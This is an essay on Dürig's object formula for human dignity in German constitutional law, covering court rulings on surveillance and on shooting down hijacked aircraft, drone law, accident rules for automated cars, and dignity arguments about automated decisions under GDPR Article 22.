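# Dürig's object formula and human dignity arguments against automated decisions and autonomous weapons

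## Dürig's object formula and its adoption by the Federal Constitutional Court

The object formula (*Objektformel*) is a test for deciding when a state violates human dignity. Günter Dürig (1920–1996), a professor of constitutional law at Tübingen, gave it its standard wording in the 1950s when interpreting Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution. Under his test, dignity is violated when a concrete person is degraded to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula, qualified it in 1970 and relied on it in 2006 to invalidate a law that let the state shoot down hijacked passenger aircraft. Opponents of fully automated decisions and of autonomous weapons make similar arguments.

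### The dignity guarantee

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The Parliamentary Council, which drafted the Basic Law, was reacting to Nazi rule. According to the legal philosopher Horst Dreier (2001), in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, its members thought first of the stigmatisation, arbitrary policing, "protective custody", deportations and shootings that officials had carried out. They left dignity undefined, and one of them, Theodor Heuss, called it an "uninterpreted thesis". Article 79(3) forbids any constitutional amendment that affects the principles of Article 1, so no parliamentary majority can remove the guarantee of dignity.

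Human dignity also differs from other basic rights in how courts apply it. With an ordinary right, German lawyers ask whether the conduct falls within the right's scope, whether the state has interfered with it, and whether the state can justify the interference. With dignity they do not ask the third question. Teaching material from the University of Bonn explains that, on the prevailing view, every interference with dignity is a violation. This is the doctrine of absolute protection. The Federal Constitutional Court applied it in 2004 to hidden microphones in private homes. Its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* describe a core of private life that investigators may not enter, however much they stand to gain.

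Because the protection of dignity is absolute, the definition of a violation is especially important. A court can interpret freedom of movement broadly and still uphold a restriction after weighing it against other interests, but it cannot weigh dignity in this way. If the court defines a violation of dignity too broadly, laws that hardly anyone objects to become unconstitutional, and Parliament cannot make them valid even by amending the constitution.

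### What Dürig wrote

In *Der Grundrechtssatz von der Menschenwürde*, published in the journal *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, Dürig (1956) proposed the definition that came to dominate. He repeated it in the commentary on the Basic Law that he edited with Theodor Maunz. Dignity is violated when the concrete person is degraded to an object, to a mere means, to a replaceable quantity ("der konkrete Mensch zum Objekt, zu einem bloßen Mittel, zur vertretbaren Größe herabgewürdigt wird"). Dürig was not the first to bring the idea into law. The philosopher Duška Franeta (2011), in *Ljudsko dostojanstvo između pravnodogmatičkih i filozofskih zahtjeva*, a critical study of Dürig, notes that later commentators trace it to the jurist Josef Wintrich, among others.

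In Dürig's formula, an *object* is the opposite of a subject. Dürig grounded dignity in the human mind, which sets people apart from impersonal nature and enables them to become aware of themselves, determine themselves and shape their surroundings. Making someone an object means treating them as if they lacked these abilities. His examples include drugging a suspect to force out the "truth" and denying a party a hearing in court.

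A *mere means* is a person whom others use for a purpose without regard for that person's will. The phrase comes from Kant.

In German, *replaceable quantity* sounds commercial, because *vertretbar* is the civil code's word for fungible goods such as grain, which people trade by number, measure or weight. Dürig found this kind of degradation in artificial insemination with sperm from an anonymous donor, because it made the father interchangeable. Franeta rejects the example because the couple and the donor choose the procedure freely and the argument reduces fatherhood to genes. The example is an early sign of how easily people can read their own moral views into the formula when they apply it.

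### Kant's "merely" and Dürig's additions

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant demands that we treat humanity, in our own person and in everyone else's, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. Without the word "merely", this formula of humanity would absurdly forbid a passenger to use a bus driver as a means of getting to work. The passenger does nothing wrong, since the driver has agreed to the job and pursues his own purposes in doing it. Kant's example of a wrong is a borrower who promises to repay a loan, knowing he won't. The lender cannot agree to this treatment, because the plan works only if he doesn't know about it.

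Dürig's sentence resembles Kant's formula of humanity, and *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu 2014) derives it directly from that formula. But the two differ. Kant's formula applies to everyone and includes duties to oneself, whereas Dürig's is addressed first to the state. Kant also commands us to treat people as ends, while Dürig describes only the violation. In Dürig's sentence, "mere" qualifies only "means", not "object" or "replaceable quantity", so on a literal reading those two parts reach further than Kant's formula. The Court later restored the limit by writing "mere object".

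Dürig also drew on Christian personalism, which places the person between the isolated individual of liberalism and the collective of totalitarian states. In a 1952 essay he argued that a human being matures into a person through dialogue with other people, the community and God, and that the Basic Law had adopted this Christian concept. Franeta objects that a non-religious citizen could then never fully become a person, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee for everyone. Dürig left these passages out of the 1958 commentary.

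Some of their consequences remained. On Dürig's view, dignity is more than individual choice, so consent does not cure a violation, and the state may have to forbid treatment that the person concerned accepts. Because dignity belongs to the human being as such, it covers infants, the unconscious, the mentally ill, the unborn and the dead, even if they cannot exercise the capacities on which he grounded it. He also ranked the two duties in Article 1(1). The state's duty to respect dignity, by not violating it, comes before its duty to protect people from attacks by others. If the state could save one person's dignity only by violating another's, he held that it must not do so.

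### Cataloguing people: the 1969 decision

In the early 1960s a woman in the Bavarian district of Fürstenfeldbruck refused to answer the 60 questions of the microcensus, a compulsory survey of one per cent of the population. The district office fined her 100 marks. The local court doubted that the state could make people report the destination, length, transport and type of lodging of their holiday trips, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

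The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* held that treating a person as a mere object violates dignity. The state therefore may not compulsorily register and catalogue people in their entire personality, even anonymously, because that would treat them like a thing open to inventory in every respect. Data protection law grew partly out of this passage. The German text of the decision, *Mikrozensus* (1969), adds that everyone needs an "inner space" to withdraw into, which official inspection can disturb through psychological pressure alone. The court drew much of this reasoning from Wintrich and also cited Dürig.

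The woman still lost. The Court reasoned that citizens live in a community and must accept some statistical surveys as a condition of orderly planning. The questions about holidays concerned conduct in the outside world, which officials could have found out without asking her, though with much more trouble, and the law kept the answers anonymous. The survey was far from the extreme described by the object formula. The Court decided the case by distinguishing what is secret by nature from what is visible from outside, a distinction that came from its idea of a private sphere and could not have been derived from the words "mere object".

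### "Only a direction": the 1970 wiretapping judgment

A year later the Court had to decide how far the formula alone could settle a case. In 1968 Parliament had amended Article 10 of the Basic Law, which protects the privacy of post and telecommunications. To protect the constitutional order or the security of the state, the authorities could open letters and tap telephones without ever telling the person affected, and review by a body appointed by Parliament would replace review by the courts. The state of Hesse challenged the amendment, as did several lawyers and judges, and Dürig himself submitted an expert opinion. Article 79(3) bars amendments that violate human dignity, so the main question was whether secret surveillance without access to a court did so.

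By five votes to three, the Federal Constitutional Court held that it did not. The majority reasoned that violations can only be identified case by case. General formulas, such as the rule against degrading a person to an object of state power, can only indicate the direction in which to look. In its view, people are often objects of circumstances, of social development and of the law itself, which they must obey regardless of their interests. Treating a person as an object therefore violates dignity only if it also calls the person's subject quality into question in principle or shows arbitrary disregard for dignity in the individual case. Subject quality is a person's standing as a self-determining being and bearer of rights. The majority also required that the treatment express contempt for the value a human being has as a person.

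The amendment passed this test. The majority saw no contempt in the state's silence, because surveillance would fail if people were told about it. It required the substitute body to be independent and as effective as a court, since leaving people at the mercy of official discretion would violate their dignity. It also struck down part of the accompanying statute, holding that the authorities had to notify people once doing so could no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance.

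The three dissenters, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp, rejected the requirement of contempt, arguing that treating a human being as a thing violates human dignity even when done with good intentions. They wrote that the majority's reading would reduce the protection against amendment to a ban on reintroducing torture, the pillory and the methods of the Third Reich. They also answered the remark that people are objects of the law all the time. In their view, a citizen who must obey a law is still an active member of the legal community because he can defend himself in court, whereas someone under secret surveillance, who may be entirely innocent, cannot. The state disposes of him by decree, which is precisely what the dissenters understood by being an object. They feared that the same reasoning could allow a later amendment to permit "intensified" interrogation.

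The dissent has the stronger argument about intentions, and the Court's later wording moved towards it. According to the summary in the online criminal-law journal HRRS, the 2004 judgment on home surveillance held that a measure calls a person's quality as a subject into question when it lacks respect for the value that every human being has for his or her own sake. Officials may not take such a measure even to establish the truth about a crime. A lack of respect is easier to show than an expression of contempt, and it doesn't depend on what the official feels.

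### Taxes and torture

Compulsory taxation is an easy case that helps to show what each version of the test contributes. The tax office takes people's money without their consent, for purposes they may dislike, and one taxpayer's euro serves as well as another's. Read literally, Dürig's formula fits rather well, because the taxpayer is a means of raising revenue and a highly replaceable quantity. A defender of the formula who denies that taxation violates dignity has to rely on the words "mere" and "degraded" and explain why paying tax degrades nobody.

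Under the 1970 test, ordinary taxation does not violate human dignity. Taxpayers are objects of the law in the majority's sense, since they must pay regardless of their interests. But they can dispute the assessment, sue, and vote for a party that promises lower rates, so their subject quality is not in doubt. The dissenters would agree, because the taxpayer keeps a legal remedy. A tax that took what someone needs to live on would be different, because Dürig counted life below the subsistence level among the violations of dignity.

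Suppose the police torture a kidnapper to learn where he has hidden his victim. Dürig listed torture among the flagrant violations, and two parts of his formula explain why. The police turn the man's body into an instrument against his own will, and they use him purely as a source of information. The legal philosopher Maihofer illustrates the loss of standing with the testimony of Jean Améry, a torture survivor, who realized at the first blow that he was helpless and that his captors would do whatever they wanted with him. The third part of the formula, replaceability, does not fit, because the police need this particular man, who alone knows where the victim is. Replaceability therefore cannot be what distinguishes torture from the harmless case, in which the person is replaceable.

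On the Court's test, torture calls subject quality into question in principle, because it is meant to break a person's capacity to decide whether to speak. The 1970 test also requires contempt, but an officer desperate to save a child may feel no contempt for the kidnapper, only urgency. If contempt meant a state of mind, the test could fail to cover torture, its clearest case, so contempt has to describe the treatment itself. Because the protection is absolute, the child's life cannot be weighed against it. Many people find this the hardest consequence of the doctrine to accept.

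### Criticism, and what the formula is good for

The most common complaint is that the formula is empty. Franeta reports Christoph Enders's objection that Dürig merely replaced one abstraction, dignity, with others such as subject, person and freedom. *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017) goes further and argues that a court cannot bring any set of facts under the principle, so applying it can only be arbitrary. Dreier adds that the formula is circular, because under it dignity is violated when a person is degraded, and the German verb for "degrade", *herabwürdigen*, already contains the word for dignity. The tax example supports him, since the word "degraded" excluded taxation from the formula, and one must already know which treatment offends dignity to apply that word.

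A vague test attached to an absolute right also attracts claimants, and Dreier gives some examples. One man went through three courts because an official computer printed the "ö" in his name as "oe". Others claimed that their dignity was violated by having to produce expense receipts, by butter vouchers with their names on them, or by being addressed with the familiar *du* in an evening class on rhetoric. The courts rejected such claims, and Dürig himself had warned against turning dignity into small change. Dreier worries more about courts that accept dignity claims. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt found a violation in the forced use of emetics on a drug dealer who had swallowed his drugs, and it moved from Kant's idea of the person as an end in itself, through the object formula, to this result in two or three sentences.

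Others doubt that the protection is absolute. The Court often combines the dignity guarantee with rights that the state may limit, as in the general right of personality, and the limits of the untouchable core must then be defined. Dreier argues that in practice judges do this case by case and so are still balancing interests. Dignity can also support both sides of a dispute. In the case of the "Erlangen baby", where doctors kept the body of a brain-dead pregnant woman functioning, some accepted that this violated the mother's dignity but justified it by the child's interest in living. Matthias Herdegen, who rewrote the commentary on Article 1 in 2003, openly allowed an overall balancing. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former judge of the Court, considered the new text an epochal change for the worse.

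Defenders of the formula can concede much of this. They start from violations that no one disputes, such as slavery, torture and deportation, and use the formula to describe what these have in common. Dreier is no enthusiast, but he sees two advantages in this method: lawyers don't have to argue over a positive definition of dignity, and absolute protection stays credible because nobody wants to weigh slavery against anything. He also points out that a guarantee confined to such cases would change almost nothing in the everyday law of a free country, which prohibits these things anyway.

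The Court has gone beyond the evident cases, for example in its 1977 judgment on life imprisonment. According to the *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977*, it upheld the life sentence for murder on the condition, among others, that the prisoner keep in principle a chance of regaining freedom. Later courts can argue from this rule by analogy, but it does not follow from the formula alone. It also requires the premise that a person locked up without any prospect of release has lost something essential to being a subject, and that premise rests on a view of what imprisonment does to people. The lawyer Hans Peter Bull (2024) argues more generally that highly abstract ideas seldom lead to clear results, and that when they do, it is usually for a single area of regulation.

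## The 2006 ruling on shooting down hijacked aircraft

On 11 September 2001 hijackers seized four passenger aircraft in the United States and flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died. On 5 January 2003 an armed man took a light aircraft in Germany, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless the authorities let him telephone the United States. Police cleared the city centre and two fighter jets circled him. After about half an hour it was clear that he was confused and acting alone. He was allowed to make the call, then landed and did not resist arrest.

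Parliament responded to both events with the Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. Its most controversial part was section 14(3) (Moller 2006, *On treating persons as ends*). This let the armed forces fire on an aircraft if the circumstances made it necessary to assume that someone meant to use it to kill people, and if force was the only way to avert the danger. Pilots first had to inspect the aircraft and try to warn and divert it. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order.

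Section 14(3) did not mention passengers, and its supporters disagreed about whether it allowed killing them. The BVerfG's *Urteil vom 15. Februar 2006* (2006), the German text of the later ruling, records both positions. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, defended the section as a rule for killing a smaller number of people to prevent a larger number of deaths. The Green parliamentary group told the Court it had voted for the section on the understanding that it did not allow killing innocent people on board.

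Six people who often travelled by air brought a constitutional complaint. They were four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). One of them was Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the Bundestag.

### Why the Court gave two grounds

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared section 14(3) void, first because the federation had no power to enact it. In Germany the states run the police, and Article 35 of the Basic Law allows the armed forces to help them in a natural disaster or an especially grave accident. The Court accepted that an imminent crash could count as such an accident, but held that soldiers helping the police may not use specifically military weapons, such as those of a fighter jet.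 The Act also let a single minister decide in emergencies affecting several states, where the Basic Law requires the whole cabinet to decide.

An article on E-IR, a website on international relations, points out that the question of powers takes up two thirds of the decision and that the Court could have stopped there. In *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, the constitutional lawyer Lepsius explains that the second ground, human dignity, meant Parliament could not save the law by amending the Basic Law. An amendment could have supplied the missing power, as some politicians had already proposed, but Parliament cannot remove the principle of human dignity by amendment.

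### The argument from dignity

The Basic Law allows statutes to limit the right to life, which is why police may sometimes shoot. The Court therefore could not strike down section 14(3) merely because it allowed the state to take lives. It reasoned that life is the "vital basis" of dignity, so a statute limiting the right to life must also respect the dignity guarantee. To test whether the section violated dignity, the Court used the object formula with the 1970 qualification, in the later wording under which a violation requires a lack of respect rather than contempt.

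The Court then applied this test to the passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft. They cannot escape and have lost control over their circumstances, which makes them objects of the hijackers. If the air force shoots down the aircraft, the state also treats them as objects by using their killing as a means to save people on the ground. It disposes of their lives unilaterally, although they are victims who need its protection. In the Court's view, this turns them into things and strips them of their rights.

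The Court added that the minister would seldom know enough about the situation on board. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit had told the judges that interceptor pilots can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent and learn little from looking at it. The hijackers' aims would remain a matter of speculation to the end. Cabin crew said that the situation on board could change within seconds, while news of it had to reach the ground through the cockpit. Lepsius, who considers the provision largely symbolic, estimates that it would take about 15 minutes to raise the alarm and another 15 for the jets to arrive, in a country that an airliner can cross in an hour.

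Neither uncertainty nor helplessness is the decisive step in this argument. Uncertainty makes the killing worse, but the Court wrote that it was inconceivable "especially" under such uncertainty, so the statute would have been unconstitutional even with perfect information. People in the target area are as helpless as those on board, since, as the Court observed, they typically cannot get out of the way.

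The claim that the state uses the passengers' deaths as a means is also open to question. A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs needs that patient's body, whereas the air force needs nothing from the passengers. Shooting would work equally well if the cabin were empty, so their deaths are, strictly speaking, a side effect of destroying the aircraft. A defender of the ruling can reply that the side effect is certain and that the missile is aimed at the aircraft they are sitting in. But the argument then rests on the premise that a state which knowingly kills innocent people for the benefit of others denies their standing as bearers of rights, and no longer on the word "means". Many people will accept this premise, but it doesn't follow from the wording of the object formula.

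### Five defences of the statute

Some supporters of the Act argued that people who board an aircraft nowadays know the danger and presumably consent to being shot down if the aircraft is used as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court called this an "entirely preposterous fiction". It did not have to decide whether real consent would have mattered, though on Dürig's view it would not have.

A stronger argument is that the passengers will die anyway. The Court answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. It also doubted the prediction, because nobody on the ground can reliably tell whether there is still a chance of rescue. On 11 September 2001, the fourth aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly after passengers intervened. Where death is certain, this doubt doesn't apply, and the Court's answer depends entirely on the claim that the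 last few minutes of life deserve equal protection. That claim is a reason not to treat the passengers as already dead, but it doesn't establish that shortening their lives by minutes degrades them to objects. For that, the Court again needs its premise about deliberate killing by the state.

The federal government argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon against their will, and that the state's measures were directed at them only for this reason. This was the easiest defence to reject with the object formula. The Court replied that anyone who counts human beings as components of an aircraft sees them as part of a thing.

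Others argued that people have a duty to sacrifice their lives if nothing else can save the community. The Court left open whether such a duty exists, because section 14(3) was about preventing grave accidents, not attacks meant to destroy the state and its legal order. Criminals without political aims or mentally unstable people might also cause such accidents.

The Court also considered the state's duty to protect the people on the ground. The government argued that the duty not to kill has no priority over this duty, because human life is at stake on both sides. The Court replied that the authorities have wide discretion in how they protect people, but may use only means that the constitution allows. Like Dürig, it thus gave the duty not to kill priority over the duty to protect.

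### Aircraft carrying only attackers

If only hijackers had been on board, shooting down the aircraft would not have violated human dignity. The Court held that the state treats an attacker as a subject, not a mere object, when it holds him responsible for the consequences of his own decisions. He can also avert the shot at any time by turning away or landing, and if he is wrongly suspected, he can show this by cooperating. His right to life is still subject to an ordinary proportionality test, under which saving the people on the ground justifies killing him.

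The argument works well for a determined terrorist but less well for someone like the man over Frankfurt, whose confusion may have limited his capacity for self-determined conduct. The Court did not discuss this difference, although it acknowledged that the Act covered mentally unstable people. Justifying the shooting of such a person would require a principle of defence against dangerous people that does not depend on blame.

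The Court also considered people on the ground, whom the state must protect from falling debris. It referred to evidence that the air force should not fire if debris is certain to harm people in a densely populated area. It struck down this part of section 14(3) too, because the federation lacked the power to enact any of the provision.

### One hundred passengers and a thousand people on the ground

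Suppose a hijacked aircraft with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium, where the impact will kill 1,000 people. Not counting the hijackers, 100 people die if the air force shoots the aircraft down over open country, and 1,100 die if it doesn't. Shooting saves 1,000 lives, and the passengers lose only the minutes before the impact.

Under the Court's reasoning, dignity has absolute protection, so no benefit can justify violating it, and the answer would be the same for one passenger and 10,000 spectators. Each spectator can demand that the state protect them, but only by constitutional means, and this limit holds however many spectators there are. According to the Court, the complainants argued that the state may not kill people on the ground that they are fewer than those it hopes to save.

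Counting lives would also justify shooting down more aircraft than the statute's defenders wanted. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft will hit the stadium, and assume that otherwise everyone survives. Shooting it down kills 100 people, while holding fire kills 1,100 × *p* on average, so shooting minimises expected deaths once *p* exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. A minister who followed this rule would shoot down airliners that were almost ten times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Lepsius remarks that dubious incidents, such as lost radio contact, occur in air traffic every other day. Section 14(3) required much firmer evidence, so even the legislature did not rely on numbers alone.

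The harder objection concerns the difference between killing and failing to save. If the minister holds fire, 1,000 people die whom he could have saved, and they might well complain that the state has disposed of their lives too. The Bundestag had argued that the hijacker robs the passengers of their dignity and that the state merely reacts. The Court agreed that the hijackers degrade the passengers but held that the state also degrades them if it shoots. It did not say that the state degrades the people in the stadium if it lets the aircraft reach them. Treating the two cases differently requires the premise that killing wrongs a person in a way that failing to rescue them does not. That premise is widely shared and fits the Court's distinction between respecting and protecting, but the object formula provides no argument for it.

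Sorgner, in *Kant, Nietzsche and the Moral Prohibition*, considers an aircraft that seems to be flying into a nuclear power station, and concludes that Germany should change its law on treating a person solely as a means. So many people could die in his example that many supporters of the rule would hesitate to apply it. The Court's reservation about attacks on the state's existence does not obviously help them, because an attack can cause enormous loss of life without aiming to overthrow the constitutional order. A defender of the rule must either accept those deaths or give up absolute protection once some number of lives is at risk, and explain why that number should not be lower.

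Lepsius approves of the outcome but criticises the Court's habit since 1975 of joining life and dignity. He argues that if every taking of life touches dignity, Parliament can no longer limit the right to life, although the Basic Law allows it to. He reads the 2006 judgment as a return to the older object formula, which concerns how the law treats people rather than whether they live. Ladiges objects in *Comment* that Lepsius misinterpreted the Court in certain respects. The judgment only partly supports Lepsius's reading, since the judges treated the passengers' status as decisive but also described life and dignity as closely linked. Lepsius also expected the duty of protection to disappear, but the Court relied on it to justify shooting at attackers.

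### What a minister may still do

The judgment concerns what Parliament may authorise. The Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open how criminal law should judge a minister who gives the order anyway, or a pilot who carries it out. It also described the forbidden measures as deployments outside a state of war. This restriction matters when opponents of autonomous weapons cite the case.

Lepsius argues that the distinction between a statute and a single act has a purpose. The Court denied Parliament the right to make "tragic choices" in advance, and whoever acts in such an emergency cannot rely on the authority of the law. Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006), a post on a legal blog, goes further, arguing that the duty of protection gives officials a power to shoot, but that no statute should confirm it, because officials ought to face their conscience and the consequences.

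This second position is difficult to reconcile with the judgment. If the state can fulfil its duty of protection only by constitutional means, that duty cannot give a minister the power to violate dignity. It is easier to say that shooting down the aircraft remains unlawful, but that a criminal court may excuse the person who did it. That leaves a heavy burden on soldiers. Their association had complained to the Court that the Act did not reliably protect them from prosecution, and after the ruling they had no statute to rely on.

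### Later decisions and the law on drones

The Constitutional Court later partly revised the ground concerning federal powers. In July 2012 its plenum, in which both senates sit together, gave up the complete ban on military weapons in disaster relief. The armed forces may now use them inside Germany, but only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. In March 2013 the Second Senate confirmed that the cabinet as a whole must decide when an emergency affects several states, even if time is short. Neither decision reversed the ruling on dignity, so a statute that allowed a passenger aircraft to be shot down would still be void.

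The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a government bill, brought the subject back to Parliament after a rise in drone sightings over critical infrastructure since Russia's attack on Ukraine. Before the bill, soldiers helping the police against a drone could force it away or fire warning shots but not shoot it down. A new section 15a allows them to use weapons or other means, such as jammers, to prevent an especially grave accident. According to the government's reasons, this applies only when someone means to use the drone against human lives or a critical facility and force is the only defence.

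That condition closely resembles the old section 14(3), but the new power covers only unmanned aircraft and also protects facilities such as gas terminals. The Court had declared in 2006 that shooting down unmanned aircraft raised no dignity problem. With nobody on board, the remaining risk to life is on the ground, and the soldiers must still choose the least harmful measure and avoid disproportionate damage.

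On 26 February 2026, the Bundestag adopted the government's bill amending the Aviation Security Act without changes (Bundestag, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026). The governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it together with the far-right AfD (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026). On 6 March, the Bundesrat let the law pass without calling for mediation (Bundesrat, *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026). By June, the Bundeswehr's *Rechtslage Inland* (2026) stated that the armed forces had wider powers and that legal gaps had been closed.

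The continuing dispute is about whether the police or the armed forces may act. According to Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026), the armed forces are responsible for defending military sites against reconnaissance drones, and the state police for defending civilian sites. After a drone attack with explosives on Leipzig airport, Groh argued in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung* (2026) that Germany needs neither a constitutional amendment nor a wider concept of defence, as long as police and soldiers train together for such crises.

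### Accident rules for self-driving cars

The prohibition on weighing lives reappears in the rules for automated driving. A manufacturer decides years in advance how a car will behave if it can no longer avoid hitting someone. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published twenty rules. They forbid distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting victims against one another. People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. For example, a car may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save its occupants.

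Yet the commission also considered that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general could be justifiable, despite the apparent conflict with the ban on offsetting. It explained that the programmer does not know who the victims will be, and that a general rule can lower the risk for every road user equally. A minister who orders an aircraft shot down, by contrast, condemns the particular people on board. The commission also held that nobody can standardise genuine dilemmas between one life and another in a way that makes the programming ethically beyond question.

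Parliament adopted part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. The section has no rule on whether the system may consider the number of lives.

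The argument from equal risk, though attractive, would also have supported the Aviation Security Act. Someone who did not know whether they would be among the 100 passengers or the 1,000 spectators would face certain death if the air force held fire and a risk of about 9 per cent if it shot, so they would have every reason to choose the statute in advance. The Court rejected the claim that real passengers had consented to such a rule, but it did not examine what people would choose if they did not know which group they would be in. Anyone who allows the calculation for cars but forbids it for aircraft has to hold that setting a general rule for unknown victims differs morally from applying it to people whom the state can already identify. Section 14(3) is a difficult case even on that view, because Parliament also enacted it before anyone knew who would be on board.

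## Dignity arguments against fully automated decisions and Article 22 of the GDPR

### Obeying a traffic light

German lawyers were arguing about machines and dignity well before data protection law existed. In German law, a red traffic light is an administrative act, an official order to the driver, and machines have issued such orders since the 1950s. When the lights were new, jurists debated at length whether obeying them was compatible with the dignity guarantee. Gabriele Britz recounted the dispute to law graduates in Giessen in *Rechtsmaschinen und Menschenrecht* (2019), while she was a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court.

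One objection was that people should not have to obey a thing. Its supporters argued that human beings are God's creatures and answerable to God, so obeying a robot unconditionally makes them dependent in a way that contradicts human nature. Opponents replied that people program traffic lights completely, so a driver who stops at red is obeying other people, who set the rule in advance.

Other critics objected to the light's rigidity. A police officer can respond to changing traffic, while the light runs through its phases even when the crossing road is empty. These critics asked whether dignity requires someone to regulate each situation individually. According to Britz, this objection failed because people came to think that the gain in road safety outweighed the drawbacks.

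Weighing a machine's rigidity against gains in safety is a strange way to answer a dignity objection. If dignity is protected absolutely, no gain in safety can justify violating it, so anyone who weighs the two must already believe that rigidity does not violate dignity. Rigidity may still be a defect, because a machine that follows fixed rules handles unusual cases badly. Both objections also appear in the debate about computers that decide on loans, taxes and jobs.

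### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

France was the first country to legislate on automated decisions. Its data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's conduct even partly on an automated profile of their personality. Authorities and companies could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as the only basis. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

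The European Commission took up the French idea in the early 1990s, when it was drafting a data protection directive. It wanted people to take part in decisions that matter to them, and it feared that powerful institutions would decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow", the profile built from records about them. Its amended proposal of 1992 added the concern that, because a computer's result looks objective and beyond dispute, officials and employees may give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility.

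Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave everyone the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and rested solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Contracts and national laws could provide exceptions.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018. Under Article 22(1), people have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) makes three exceptions:

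- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

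### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22(1) prohibits solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The wording supports the second reading, since the provision uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object. By contrast, the EU legislature used the word "prohibited" when it wanted a prohibition in its 2016 directive on police data.

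The exceptions support reading Article 22 as a prohibition. If people had to object before Article 22 protected them, anyone who kept silent would already have accepted the automated decision, and an exception for explicit consent would have little purpose. A prohibition is also more practical, because people often don't know that a computer has decided about them and so cannot object. Europe's data protection authorities adopted this reading in guidelines in 2018. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in its SCHUFA judgment, holding that Article 22(1) prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

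Reading Article 22 as a prohibition fits Dürig's understanding of dignity better than reading it as a right that people can lose by keeping silent, since he held that a violation of dignity remains a violation even if the person consents. But the exception for explicit consent conflicts with his view even if Article 22 is read as a prohibition.

### Three claims about dignity

German commentators often explain Article 22 by reference to dignity. Their arguments start from the object formula and conclude that solely automated decisions violate dignity. To get from one to the other, they need a further premise, and the literature contains three:

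- *Influence:* a person is a mere object of a decision if they cannot understand it or affect its outcome.
- *Answerability:* a person is a mere object of a decision if no human being answers for its content.
- *Machine judgment:* a person is a mere object whenever a machine judges them, even if it is transparent, accurate and open to correction.

Hartmann and Kriebel (2021), in the conference presentation *Art. 22 DSGVO, Art. 1 GRCh und HAL 9000*, test all three. On influence, they quote the commentator Scholz, who wants to protect people from being at the mercy of an opaque technical process in which they cannot assert their rights and interests. They reply that influence matters only if the decision is wrong or the case is exceptional. If a machine makes few mistakes, those mistakes hardly justify a complete ban. Demanding exceptions for individual cases conflicts with equal treatment,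 although algorithms are usually criticized for discriminating. They conclude that the quality of machine decisions, compared with that of human decisions, can hardly justify a general prohibition.

However, they define influence narrowly, as the ability to adjust the factors inside the system that determine its decision. A person can also influence a decision by reporting a fact that the form has no field for. The claim about influence has a firm basis in Dürig's work, since he counted the denial of a hearing in court among his examples of degradation. But it is an objection to any decision made without a hearing, including one by an official who refuses to listen, and not to an automated decision that the person can effectively challenge.

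Scholz also argues that a natural person must always take responsibility for the content of a burdensome value judgment. Hartmann and Kriebel explain that only someone able to communicate, judge and act can be responsible, and that acting in this sense requires consciousness and free will, which current machines lack. The law can partly fill the resulting gap in responsibility by making operators liable without fault, shifting the burden of proof or holding companies responsible. Criminal guilt is harder to assign because it depends on human conduct. But Hartmann and Kriebel doubt that Article 22 is meant to close gaps in legal liability, since it has exceptions, and they consider moral responsibility instead.

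A bank that uses scoring software still answers for it in many ways. Its managers chose the program and set the minimum score, and customers can sue the bank. The claim therefore needs the stronger premise that someone must answer for applying the rule to this particular person. Dürig's formula doesn't contain this premise, but one can defend the premise on the ground that a person can demand reasons only from someone who can give them.

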